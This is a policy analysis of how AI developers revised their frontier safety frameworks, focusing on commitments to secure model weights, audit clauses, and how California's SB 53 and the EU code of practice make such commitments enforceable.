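Across the 12 revisions, companies made 306 changes to existing commitments. In 230 of these (75%), they weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it out of the framework. The revisions also added 173 new commitments, and counting all of them as strengthening would lower the share to 48%. Zhu counts a commitment as weakened even if it also became stronger in another respect, but excluding these mixed cases only lowers the share from 75% to 70%.

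Readers are also less likely to learn about a weakening than about a strengthening. On the strict measure, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient measure, the figures were 33% and 30%, a gap that could easily be due to chance. So companies seem about as likely to mention the area of a commitment whether they weakened or strengthened it, but less likely to say clearly what changed when they weakened it.

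Longer accounts of a revision didn't help much. Companies that listed more separate changes tended to leave fewer unmentioned, although eight revisions are too few to be sure. Redlines worked best. Zhu traced one revision that Anthropic had redlined, from version 3.0 to 3.1, and found all five material changes marked. A reader with only Anthropic's two written summaries could have clearly identified just three of them. But a redline doesn't show which changes matter, or whether they make a commitment stronger or weaker.

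### The figures for security, and their limits

Zhu found 34 material changes to security commitments, 29 of them in revisions with a published account. Companies announced 13 of these 29, partially announced nine and didn't mention seven. The share of silent changes is therefore 55% on the strict measure, which counts partial announcements as silent, and 24% on the lenient one, which doesn't. These rates look slightly better than the overall record, but the difference may not be real, because with so few changes the strict rate has a 95% interval of 38% to 72%.

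The category also leaves out some promises about weights. Zhu files outside audits under third-party involvement, and a promise to delete weights under the consequences of a result, so the 34 do not include two of the most important changes to Anthropic's promises about weights.

The study's main weakness is that only language models, and no other person, checked Zhu's coding. The models were all versions of Claude, which is made by one of the companies in the study. Two of them coded a sample of 50 commitments and agreed with Zhu only moderately on whether companies had announced the changes. Their agreement scores of 0.59 and 0.60 fall below 0.667, a common minimum for even tentative conclusions. Most of the disagreements were about whether a change was announced or only partially announced.

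The lenient rate is probably less reliable than the strict rate. It fell from 53% to 30% after Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%.

A silent change also doesn't show that a company meant to hide anything. The people who write a changelog may list the changes they worked on and overlook the rest. It is unclear whether 64% is unusually high, because Zhu had no comparable figure for other industries' standards.

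### Anthropic's wording in 2023 and 2024

Anthropic (2023) described the security it would need at ASL-3 largely as a list of measures. In version 2.0, a year later, it instead described the attackers it should be able to stop.

| Subject | September 2023 | October 2024 | Effect on checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | Non-state attackers, with "some defense" against states | Lists of groups in and out of scope | Easier |
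| Storage of weights | "Must be centralized and restricted" | No separate rule | Harder |
| Access to weights | Should be through managed interfaces, not direct downloads | Minimised and monitored, as an expected measure | Harder |
| Insiders | Insider programmes should require "multi-party controls" | "Robust" controls against most insider risk, none named | Harder |
| Staff devices | Should run only allowed software | Binary authorisation, as an expected measure | Harder |
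| Attack exercises | A dedicated team with access to design and code must support tests for insider threats | Independent expert tests, as an expected part of audit plans | Harder |
| Resources | Funding for "substantial capacity" | Roughly 5–10% of staff expected to work on security | Slightly easier |

Under the 2023 text, an auditor could have asked an ordinary researcher to try to download the weights. A successful download would have shown that Anthropic's security didn't match its description. After October 2024, the same download would have been a reason to doubt that Anthropic was "highly protected", but it would not have broken a specific rule.

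Anthropic's 2023 text also varied in firmness, using "must" for storage but "should" for indirect access and multi-party controls. Anthropic introduced the list with "We commit", so "should" was probably meant to bind, but it committed to "security themes" and called the list a summary.

Anthropic also promised "a more comprehensive list of our implemented ASL-3 security measures" after RAND published its report, which came out in May 2024. A critic commenting on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a post about version 2.0, says the list never appeared.

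The non-binding list Anthropic published in October 2024 was the nearest substitute at the time, and the same post praises Anthropic for sharing it. The activation report of May 2025 came closer, but version 2.0 had already dropped the promise by replacing the passage that contained it. Anthropic had set no deadline, so it never clearly broke the promise.

The 2024 changelog described the ASL-3 requirements collectively as "less prescriptive" than before. Readers would have had to compare the two versions to find out that the text no longer ruled out direct downloads.

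Commenters on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* disagreed about whether the change was a loss. One thought the new standard too vague to be a real if-then commitment. Another replied that it was much more specific about which attackers Anthropic had to stop and how it would assess its defences. The first commenter then agreed that promising particular measures in advance could waste resources, since nobody yet knew which would work best, but added that strong versions of the new approach needed outside auditors. This seems right, because without an outside auditor the company judges its own compliance with an outcome standard, whereas a reader with one inside source could have caught a breach of the download rule.

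Anthropic's 2023 policy required tests of dangerous capabilities every three months. In October 2024, the company disclosed that it had finished its latest round three days late, and it extended the interval to six months. It explained that the shorter interval had led to rushed tests, which is plausible, and the lapse was harmless. Among other lessons, Anthropic concluded that its policies needed more flexibility. But it could report being three days late only because the old policy set a specific interval.

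### What left the policy in February 2026

Version 3.0 changed much more. The table lists four security-related commitments from version 2.2, with Zhu's verdict on whether readers could learn of each change from Anthropic's account.

| Commitment in version 2.2 | After the rewrite | Zhu's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Develop plans to audit the security programme and share the findings with management | A shorter statement in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework | Silent |
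| Delete model weights as a last resort if Anthropic can't protect them well enough | Removed | Announced |
| Pause training of a model as capable as one that needs ASL-3 security until that security is in place | Replaced by promises to delay that depend on competitors | Announced |
| Keep a list of other capabilities that may need stronger safeguards | Removed | Silent |

Under the audit clause in version 2.2, an auditor could have asked for Anthropic's audit plans and the findings that management had received. Anthropic also expected the plans to include testing a sample of controls to see whether they worked. In the compliance framework, Anthropic writes that security controls are "regularly tested and independently reviewed". This wording is firmer in that it describes a practice rather than a plan, but Anthropic doesn't say how often this happens or mention sampling controls or reporting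 to management.

Anthropic may not have moved the clause. It first published the compliance framework in December 2025, two months before the rewrite, and the statement may have been there from the start, since the framework's changelog mentions no change to security testing. Outsiders can't check this without the three earlier versions, which Anthropic had withdrawn from the hosting site. Zhu could find only the July 2026 version. Zhu first coded the clause as removed, then changed this to relocated after other runs of the coding disagreed.

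An auditor could have tested the promise to delete weights by looking for copies that should no longer have existed. Zhu originally coded the promise's removal as partially announced, but now counts it as announced because Anthropic's post about version 3.0 said the company was adopting "more realistic unilateral commitments". This reading is generous, since the post doesn't mention deletion.

Anthropic weakened its promise to pause in two stages. In 2023, it committed to pause scaling its models, delay deploying them, or both, whenever it couldn't keep up with its safety procedures. Version 2.0 replaced this with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk". Zhu codes this change as silent. Version 2.2 still had a narrower promise to pause training while security was missing. An auditor could have checked that promise by comparing the training records with the date when Anthropic decided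 its security was sufficient.

Anthropic now promises to delay development mainly when it has a clear lead or when all competitors with similarly capable models can argue strongly that they have contained catastrophic risk. In the second case, it will delay until it matches their "overall risk reduction posture" as far as it can tell. An auditor would need evidence about other companies' models or safeguards to check either promise. Anthropic itself expects that it will often lack the information to know whether either case applies.

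In version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, the list of other capabilities had one entry, cyber operations, which Anthropic said might require the ASL-3 Security Standard. Version 3.4 has no threshold for hacking ability, so under that version, a model becoming very good at breaking into computers would not by itself trigger stronger protection for its weights.

Any reader can check one promise about revisions. In version 2.0, Anthropic said it would "record any differences from the prior draft in a change log", as *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quotes it, and version 3.4 contains almost the same words. The changelog entry for version 3.0 is only two sentences long, describing the update as a comprehensive rewrite and linking to Anthropic's announcement for a summary. If 27 of the 86 material changes appear nowhere in Anthropic's account, it did not record "any differences" in the ordinary sense.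 Anthropic could reasonably reply that both versions are online and that an itemised list of changes to a complete rewrite would be very long, but a list of 86 changes would fill only a few pages.

### Anthropic's reasons and its redlines

Anthropic says it gave up the unconditional pause partly because, if one developer paused while others with weaker protections carried on, those others would set the pace and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledges that this hasn't happened yet but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

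This argument explains the pause much better than it explains the audit clause, because keeping a duty to plan security audits would not have made Anthropic fall behind its rivals. Anthropic's more relevant reason for dropping that duty is that it has found lists of required controls "overly rigid" when planning for future models, although an audit plan doesn't fix which controls a company must use.

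GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* argues that honesty about constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company won't follow in practice, but warns that other companies may use the update as an excuse to weaken theirs. A promise that nobody intends to keep does mislead readers. But training a model without the required security would have broken Anthropic's old promise, and it may now comply with the policy. The new text is probably a more accurate guide to what Anthropic will do, but it gives an auditor fewer ways to show that Anthropic has failed.

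*responsible scaling policy v3*, a post by someone who worked with METR on the original idea, says one goal of the pause was also to make developers work urgently on safeguards, since they couldn't train a more dangerous model without them. Anthropic hopes the public goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap will now do this. It promises to try not to make a goal easier just because it couldn't meet it, and to keep old Roadmaps online, so readers can at least see when a goal changes.

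Version 3 also gives readers a new way to follow changes to Anthropic's safeguards. When Anthropic describes a safeguard in a Risk Report, it must either keep to that description or track and report noteworthy changes. However, Anthropic decides which changes are noteworthy and may redact sensitive details.

Anthropic is the only one of the 12 companies for which Zhu found published redlines. It has published them for five of its eight revisions, including the one that changed the insider footnote in May 2025. The three without redlines include its two largest revisions, from version 1.0 to 2.0 and from 2.2 to 3.0. A redline of a complete rewrite would be almost entirely marked up, so readers would probably learn more from the kind of list that Zhu proposes, which gives each material change and its direction. For version 3.0, such a list might have included the removal of the promise to delete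 model weights.

### Changes by OpenAI and Google

OpenAI made its security text easier to check in version 2 by replacing a vague requirement from the 2023 beta with the list of practices for High models. This was unusual for that revision, since by Zhu's count 30 of 32 changes to existing commitments weakened them.

OpenAI also added a footnote that may narrow which models the security duty covers, but didn't mention it in its 12-item changelog. Under the footnote, if a model is below the High threshold, versions made by training it further, compressing it or teaching another model to imitate it will ordinarily need no extra safety measures. This makes sense for a compressed copy, which is rarely more capable than the original, but further training can add abilities.

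Google strengthened its recommendations between versions 3.0 and 3.1 by raising three thresholds to level 2+. The revision contained ten strengthenings and six weakenings, making it one of the few in which strengthenings outnumbered weakenings. On the strict measure, readers of Google's account could identify eight of the strengthenings but none of the weakenings.

In the revision before that, Google had loosened the trigger for security level 3. In version 2.0, the level applied to a model that "can or has been used" to accelerate AI progress substantially, with a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example. In version 3.0, the model must already have been used this way, and the comparison is with unspecified "historical rates". Auditors therefore no longer have a number or a baseline to check against, and the security recommendation may now start only after the acceleration has happened.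 Google said it had "sharpened" its capability levels. In the same revision, it replaced three named councils with an "appropriate governance function", which is one reason outsiders can't now tell who decides.

Companies sometimes change a framework without giving it a new version number. Zhu found nine files that developers had replaced under the same label. Most of the edits were trivial, such as spelling corrections, but Meta narrowed the scope of its whole framework by deleting "match or" from a passage in version 1.1 about models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Zhu published a digital fingerprint of each file so that readers can check whether the copy on a company's website is still the one in the study.

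## Audit clauses, disclosure and the law

Tracking changes in a framework shows only what the company has promised, and someone has to inspect its systems to find out whether it keeps those promises. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all mention checks of their security, but they leave open most of what an auditor would need to settle before starting work. The wording has also had legal consequences since January 2026, because California can fine a developer for breaking its own framework or lying about it.

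### Who audits what

In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic committed to "develop plans" to audit its security programme and share the findings with management. A company could meet that commitment by writing a plan, even if it had not yet hired an auditor. The findings would go to managers who were already responsible for security, and Anthropic didn't promise to share them with anyone else.

Version 2.2 also had a firmer clause, under which Anthropic would commission an outside review about once a year of whether it had followed the main procedural commitments in its own policy. Because the review covered only procedure, it could confirm that the chief executive had signed a Safeguards Report, but not whether a thief could reach the weights.

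The Long-Term Benefit Trust can now request outside reviews of Risk Reports. These reviews probably cover security as the report describes it, because a report has to contain a strong argument about the risk of theft. A reviewer could object, for example, that the argument ignores contractors. But Anthropic's log entry describes a review of a report and doesn't mention access to servers or logs. If the report claimed that two people approve all access to the weights, the reviewer might have to take Anthropic's word for it.

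OpenAI requires regular outside audits of the security of High models, assuming its security appendix is binding. The auditors are to check its controls against relevant standards and the threats it has identified, but OpenAI decides which standards are relevant. This requirement is still firmer than the outside checks OpenAI describes in the main text of the Preparedness Framework. There, OpenAI says it will have outsiders test a model's dangerous capabilities when it thinks the deployment warrants it and such testing is "available and feasible". It attaches similar conditions to outside tests of its safeguards, and its Safety Advisory Group "may opt" for an independent opinion.

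Google says its infrastructure undergoes penetration testing. Such a test doesn't need a written standard, because it measures whether the testers can get in. But Google doesn't say whether the testers come from outside the company or whether they try to reach model weights.

| Clause | Who picks the auditor | What the auditor examines | Measured against | What the company promises to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
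| Anthropic 2.2, audit plans | Not stated | The security programme, with a sample of controls expected | Not stated | Nothing; findings go to management |
| Anthropic 2.2, procedural review | Anthropic | Whether Anthropic followed its procedures | The policy itself | Not stated in the clause |
| Anthropic 3.2 and later, review of Risk Reports | Anthropic, with the Trust's approval | The arguments in the report, including the one about theft | The policy's demand for a strong argument | Reviewers may publish their disagreement |
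| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | Not stated | Security controls and practices | "Relevant" standards and identified threats | Periodic summaries |
| Google 3.1 | Not stated | Resistance to a break-in | No text | Nothing |

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a non-profit's grading of AI companies, credits Anthropic with commitments to third-party audits but concludes that the companies' updated frameworks "sometimes lack" genuinely independent audits. Both judgements fit the table. Of the three companies, only Anthropic gives a body outside its management a say in choosing the reviewers, but the reviewers' task is to assess the company's reasoning, not to inspect its servers.

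Companies also cite certificates. Under ISO 27001, a certification body checks that a company has a working system for managing information-security risks. In a SOC 2 Type II audit, an accounting firm tests whether the controls a company has described worked over a period of months. The SOC 2 audit is much closer to what a reader of a framework would want to know. But the company helps define which systems the audit covers, so a training cluster that no customer uses could fall outside it.

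Anthropic likewise describes accredited certifications as independent validation of its risk framework. One relevant standard, ISO 42001, covers how a company manages AI in general, so an auditor could certify Anthropic under it without checking whether the company had kept the security commitments in its Responsible Scaling Policy.

### What outsiders have found

In the best-known outside challenge to one of these clauses, Habryka argued from public facts, without an audit, that Anthropic was probably in breach of version 2.2. He acknowledged that a company can't easily prove such things in public without helping attackers, but remained sceptical "given just your word". He offered to bet on how neutral third parties would read the disputed passage about insiders, and put his confidence at about 75%.

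The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study of how well AI companies had fulfilled previous voluntary commitments. They did best on marking AI-generated content, for example with watermarks, and worst on securing model weights. This is a bad sign, but only limited evidence of bad security. Outsiders can look for a watermark, but they cannot distinguish a company that guards its weights well and publishes nothing about it from one that guards them badly.

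### What California requires

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than $10^{26}$ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These developers must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

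The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including how it protects "unreleased model weights" from unauthorised modification or transfer "by internal or external parties". The word "internal" matters because Anthropic's old ASL-3 standard excluded employees with access to the weights. A developer's description for California must cover insiders, although the protection it describes may be rather weak.

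"Unreleased" is less clear, because the Legislature defined deploying a model but not releasing its weights. The word most naturally describes weights that the developer has not given to the public, even if customers already use the model over the internet. A developer could argue that it covers only models it has not yet launched, but that reading would leave the most widely used models unprotected, which is hard to reconcile with a rule about theft.

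California sets no minimum level of security, so a developer that accurately describes poor practices and sticks to them has met this part of the law. But developers must comply with their frameworks, so breaking a commitment in one violates the law. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered, and only the state's Attorney General can sue. The Legislature didn't say how to count violations, so three unapproved copies of the weights might be three violations or one.

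#### False statements

SB 53 also bans developers of frontier models from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they have implemented their frameworks or complied with them.

Both bans also cover statements made outside the framework, so a false claim about weight security in a system card or a blog post could violate the law if the claim concerns the management of catastrophic risk. Both exempt good-faith statements that were "reasonable under the circumstances". According to an analysis from the California State Assembly (2025), lawmakers added this exception late and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million at the same time.

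Developers may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. They must then describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as the reason for the redaction allows, and keep the unredacted version for five years. So if a developer redacts its description of who can access the weights, the Attorney General can later compare the hidden text with the facts.

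A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This makes it harder to change a framework without telling anyone. But the Legislature didn't require a list of changes, so one general explanation might be enough for a rewrite that altered dozens of commitments.

#### Who would tell the Attorney General?

*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), objects that the law provides "no systematic way to verify compliance". Enforcement has to start with press reports, whistleblowers or the Attorney General's own suspicions. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have required annual third-party audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, starting in 2030 to give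 a young auditing industry time to grow.

The final law has no such requirement. Developers must describe how they use third parties to assess risks and mitigations. When they launch a model, they must also summarise how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer that involved none could apparently comply by saying so.

The state wouldn't necessarily learn of a theft either. Developers must report a *critical safety incident* within 15 days, but a theft of weights counts as one only if it "results in death or bodily injury" or leads to one of the other listed harms. If a criminal gang copied a model and kept it for later, the developer would probably not have to report the theft until one of these harms occurred. In a June 2026 legislative proposal, Anthropic (2026) instead counted any unauthorised exfiltration of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident. This would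 be a clear improvement, because the state would learn of the theft while there might still be time to limit the damage.

Employees are the most promising remaining source of information about compliance. SB 53 protects those whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which should cover many of the engineers who guard the weights. They may go to the Attorney General if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated the transparency law. Breaking the published framework violates that law, so an engineer who sees colleagues skip a promised approval can report it. If the developer punishes the engineer and the engineer shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the developer must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have taken the same action without the report.

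Other employees have to rely on California's older whistleblower law, and the late amendments removed contractors from the new protections. This is an unfortunate gap for weight security because contractors can have access to the systems that hold the weights. To report breaches of promises the law doesn't cover, employees depend more on the company's own channels. In March 2026, Anthropic published an updated policy on reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, with more reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a violation.

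### The European code and the Illinois audits

Developers of general-purpose AI can choose to sign the European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which gives them a way to show that they are meeting their duties under the EU's AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), which compares the code with five companies' frameworks, summarises the code's sixth commitment as a promise of "adequate cybersecurity protection" for models and physical infrastructure throughout their lifecycle.

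If the commitment stopped there, it would be another adequacy judgment. But a signatory must also define a *security goal* that specifies which attackers its security is meant to stop. These have to include insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state. The signatory must then take appropriate measures to reach the goal, and the code lists measures together with the purpose of each:

- a register of every device and location where the company stores weights, so that it can account for all copies
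- access controls on those devices, with alerts if someone copies weights to a device the company doesn't manage
- encryption of weights in storage and in transit
- restricted entry to data centres, with inspections for unauthorised people and devices
- limits on who can reach the weights through software interfaces, with regular reviews of their access
- background checks on people who could reach the weights
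- independent security reviews and simulated attacks

A company may replace a measure with another that achieves the same purpose, so an auditor can ask to see the register of copies or whatever the company uses instead. It would not be enough for the company to say it considered the register unnecessary. Google's reference to RAND's goals doesn't give an auditor a comparable list of measures to start from.

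The code also states that following it is not "conclusive evidence" that a company has complied with the AI Act, so a regulator could find the overall protection inadequate even if the company had put every listed measure in place.

Illinois bill SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028, an idea that California dropped. How much these audits would reveal about weight security depends on the text that auditors measure developers against. If auditors check only whether a developer followed its own framework, a company that promised little and did it will pass. A company whose framework named its controls would face a much more demanding audit, and so would be penalised for its candour.

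Lawmakers have mostly written existing practice into law. CSIS, a research institute in Washington, reviewed state and international rules up to June 2026 in *Toward a Federal Framework*. It reported that the most ambitious state bills failed, while more modest ones that "mirror industrial practice" passed. In line with this pattern, California requires developers to publish frameworks, which leading developers already did, but doesn't specify how secure model weights must be.

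### The documents written for the law

OpenAI and Anthropic wrote frameworks to comply with California's SB 53 that are separate from their best-known ones. OpenAI designates its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, as its SB 53 framework, and the document is also the public summary of a fuller framework under the European code. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, the first such plan from a major AI company, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025).

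Anthropic said that the Responsible Scaling Policy would "remain our voluntary safety policy". Failing to maintain the ASL-3 protections promised in that policy would probably not in itself break SB 53, because the policy isn't the framework that the law requires Anthropic to follow. But if Anthropic then stated publicly that the protections were still in place, that statement could be illegal.

#### OpenAI's two texts compared

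OpenAI's legal document is more specific than the Preparedness Framework on several points and looser on others.

| Subject | Preparedness Framework 2 | Frontier Governance Framework | Easier to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| What OpenAI protects | "Systems and data"; weights not named | Model weights, by name | Governance Framework |
| Encryption | Required for data | Weights encrypted in storage and in transit | Governance Framework |
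| Second approval for access | "May" be required | An example of an access control | Governance Framework, slightly |
| Multi-factor authentication | Employees "must" use it | An example of an access control | Preparedness Framework |
| Staff | No screening named | Employees and contractors screened and trained | Governance Framework |
| Outbound data | Not named | Restricted by default where models run | Governance Framework |
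| Records of access | Required | "Detailed logging" as an example; logging of how people get interface access only a "may" | Preparedness Framework |
| Outside checks | Regular audits, standard not specified | SOC 2 Type II audits and ISO 27001 certification | Governance Framework |

The Governance Framework is also mostly in the present tense. OpenAI writes that weights "are protected" by encryption and that personnel "are screened". A regulator could show that the second statement was false by finding one unscreened contractor. Calling the list of measures "non-exhaustive" doesn't weaken it, because that only means OpenAI takes other measures too. The abbreviation "e.g." does weaken it, because it makes approval by several people only an example.

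OpenAI still gives no interval for reviewing access and doesn't say which attackers its security should stop. The European code requires signatories to define those attackers in their security goal. OpenAI may have done this in the fuller framework, but only the summary is public.

OpenAI writes that the document's processes for assessing and mitigating risk apply to models it has deployed externally, and in some cases internally. It is unclear whether this limit also applies to the separate section on security. If it does, the document might not cover the weights of a finished model until the model is deployed. The heading "Protection of unreleased model weights" suggests that OpenAI meant to cover them earlier.

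#### Anthropic's sentence about testing

Anthropic says in its Frontier Compliance Framework that its security controls are "regularly tested and independently reviewed". This would be false if nobody independent had reviewed them for several years, and an auditor could check by asking for the latest review. But the sentence doesn't specify which controls were reviewed, so a review that covered only a minor control, such as office door locks, would also fit the description. Anthropic's voluntary activation report of May 2025 gave readers far more to check about particular controls.

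When Anthropic first published the compliance framework, readers could view it online but couldn't easily download or copy it, which made it harder to keep a version for comparison. Anthropic said the law would ensure that such commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". This is partly true of the compliance framework, because of the rule on justifying changes, but not of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic rewrote less than eight weeks after the law took effect.

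### Could a regulator prove a statement false?

Suppose a developer publishes two statements in its legal framework: "A second person approves every copy of our model weights" and "Our protection of model weights is adequate." An engineer tells the Attorney General that neither is true.

To check the statement about approvals, the Attorney General compares the storage records with the approval log and finds that 12 of the past year's 600 copies had no approval, so the statement is false. The developer may reply that the falsehood wasn't material because the 12 copies were of an old, weak model. The Attorney General can check which model was copied.

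The developer may also say that it made the statement in good faith, relying on an internal dashboard that left out one rented cluster. The exception requires the statement to have been reasonable as well as honest. The developer has a decent defence if someone had recently tested the dashboard against the full list of clusters, but not if engineers had been reporting the missing cluster since the spring.

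Even a successful good-faith defence might not end the case, because the exception covers only false statements, not the duty to comply with the framework. The Attorney General could argue that making 12 copies without approval broke that duty. The developer would probably reply that it had only described its practice and never promised to continue it, but this argument is weak because the law requires it to follow the framework.

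The statement about adequacy is much harder to disprove. The Attorney General's expert could call the protection poor, the developer's expert could call it normal for the industry, and the framework contains no standard for deciding between them. The better approach is to look at what the developer knew. In *Omnicare*, a 2015 case about statements to investors, the US Supreme Court held that an opinion can mislead if the speaker leaves out important facts about its basis. A California court wouldn't have to apply the same reasoning to SB 53, but the law's ban on "misleading" statements would allow it.

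| Evidence | "A second person approves every copy" | "Our protection is adequate" |
|---|---|---|
| 12 copies without approval | Shows that it is false | Weak evidence against it |
| A hired team reached the weights, and the developer kept this quiet | No bearing, unless the team made a copy | Strong evidence that it is misleading |
| The head of security wrote that the protection was "nowhere near good enough" | No bearing | Strong evidence that the developer didn't believe it |
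| A criminal gang stole the weights | Shows that it is false if the theft created a copy without approval | Some evidence against it |

SB 53 improves on the frameworks' adequacy clauses in one respect, because it protects an honest mistake only if the mistake was also reasonable. A chief executive who calls the security adequate without reading the test results could lose that protection. But the Attorney General would first have to prove that the statement was false or misleading, and most cases would probably fail at that step because a word like "adequate" is so vague.

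### Why a cautious lawyer would remove the details

A lawyer who read both statements before publication would be tempted to delete the one about approvals. Suppose a developer risks $n$ violations, each with a penalty of $F$, and the chance that the Attorney General proves a violation is $p_s$ for a specific statement and $p_v$ for a vague one. Writing vaguely then saves the developer an expected

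$$n(p_s-p_v)F.$$

With three violations, chances of 50% and 5%, and the maximum penalty of $1 million each, the saving is $1.35 million. This is very little for a company with revenue above $500 million, so fines alone shouldn't lead a developer to write vague commitments. The bad publicity from a lawsuit probably matters more. A higher maximum would deter false statements more, but it would also increase the saving from being vague. Under the $10 million maximum in the earlier bill, the saving would have been $13.5 million.

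Criticism can have the same effect without a law. During the argument over Habryka's post, Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky concluded that the level of detail in version 2.2 was "unlikely to be a good idea" because nobody could know far enough ahead which measures would reduce risk most, which is fair. But other companies could also draw the more cynical lesson that vague policies attract less criticism, since critics could make a case against Anthropic only because it had listed attackers in its policy. Habryka replied that Anthropic could write a less detailed policy without making it more ambiguous. This seems right, since a commitment such as "A second person approves every copy" is precise but shorter than most of the passages in version 2.2 that people argued about.

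In the document California can enforce, OpenAI named more controls than one might expect, so the incentive to be vague isn't decisive. The European code is probably part of the reason, because omissions are easier to notice when a rule prescribes the subjects a developer must cover. OpenAI's headings on unreleased weights, interface access, insider threats and security assurance closely follow those in the code's list of measures. Google's phrase about hardening interface access to unreleased model parameters also matches the code.

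California law requires frameworks to cover certain subjects but doesn't specify the details, so a short paragraph about "strong access controls" might satisfy it. Without dictating how engineers protect the weights, the Legislature could require each framework to state who approves access, which attackers the developer is trying to stop, and when an outside team last tried to reach the weights. Any reader could see the violation if the date of that attempt was missing, and the Attorney General could use the testers' invoice to prove that a stated date was wrong.
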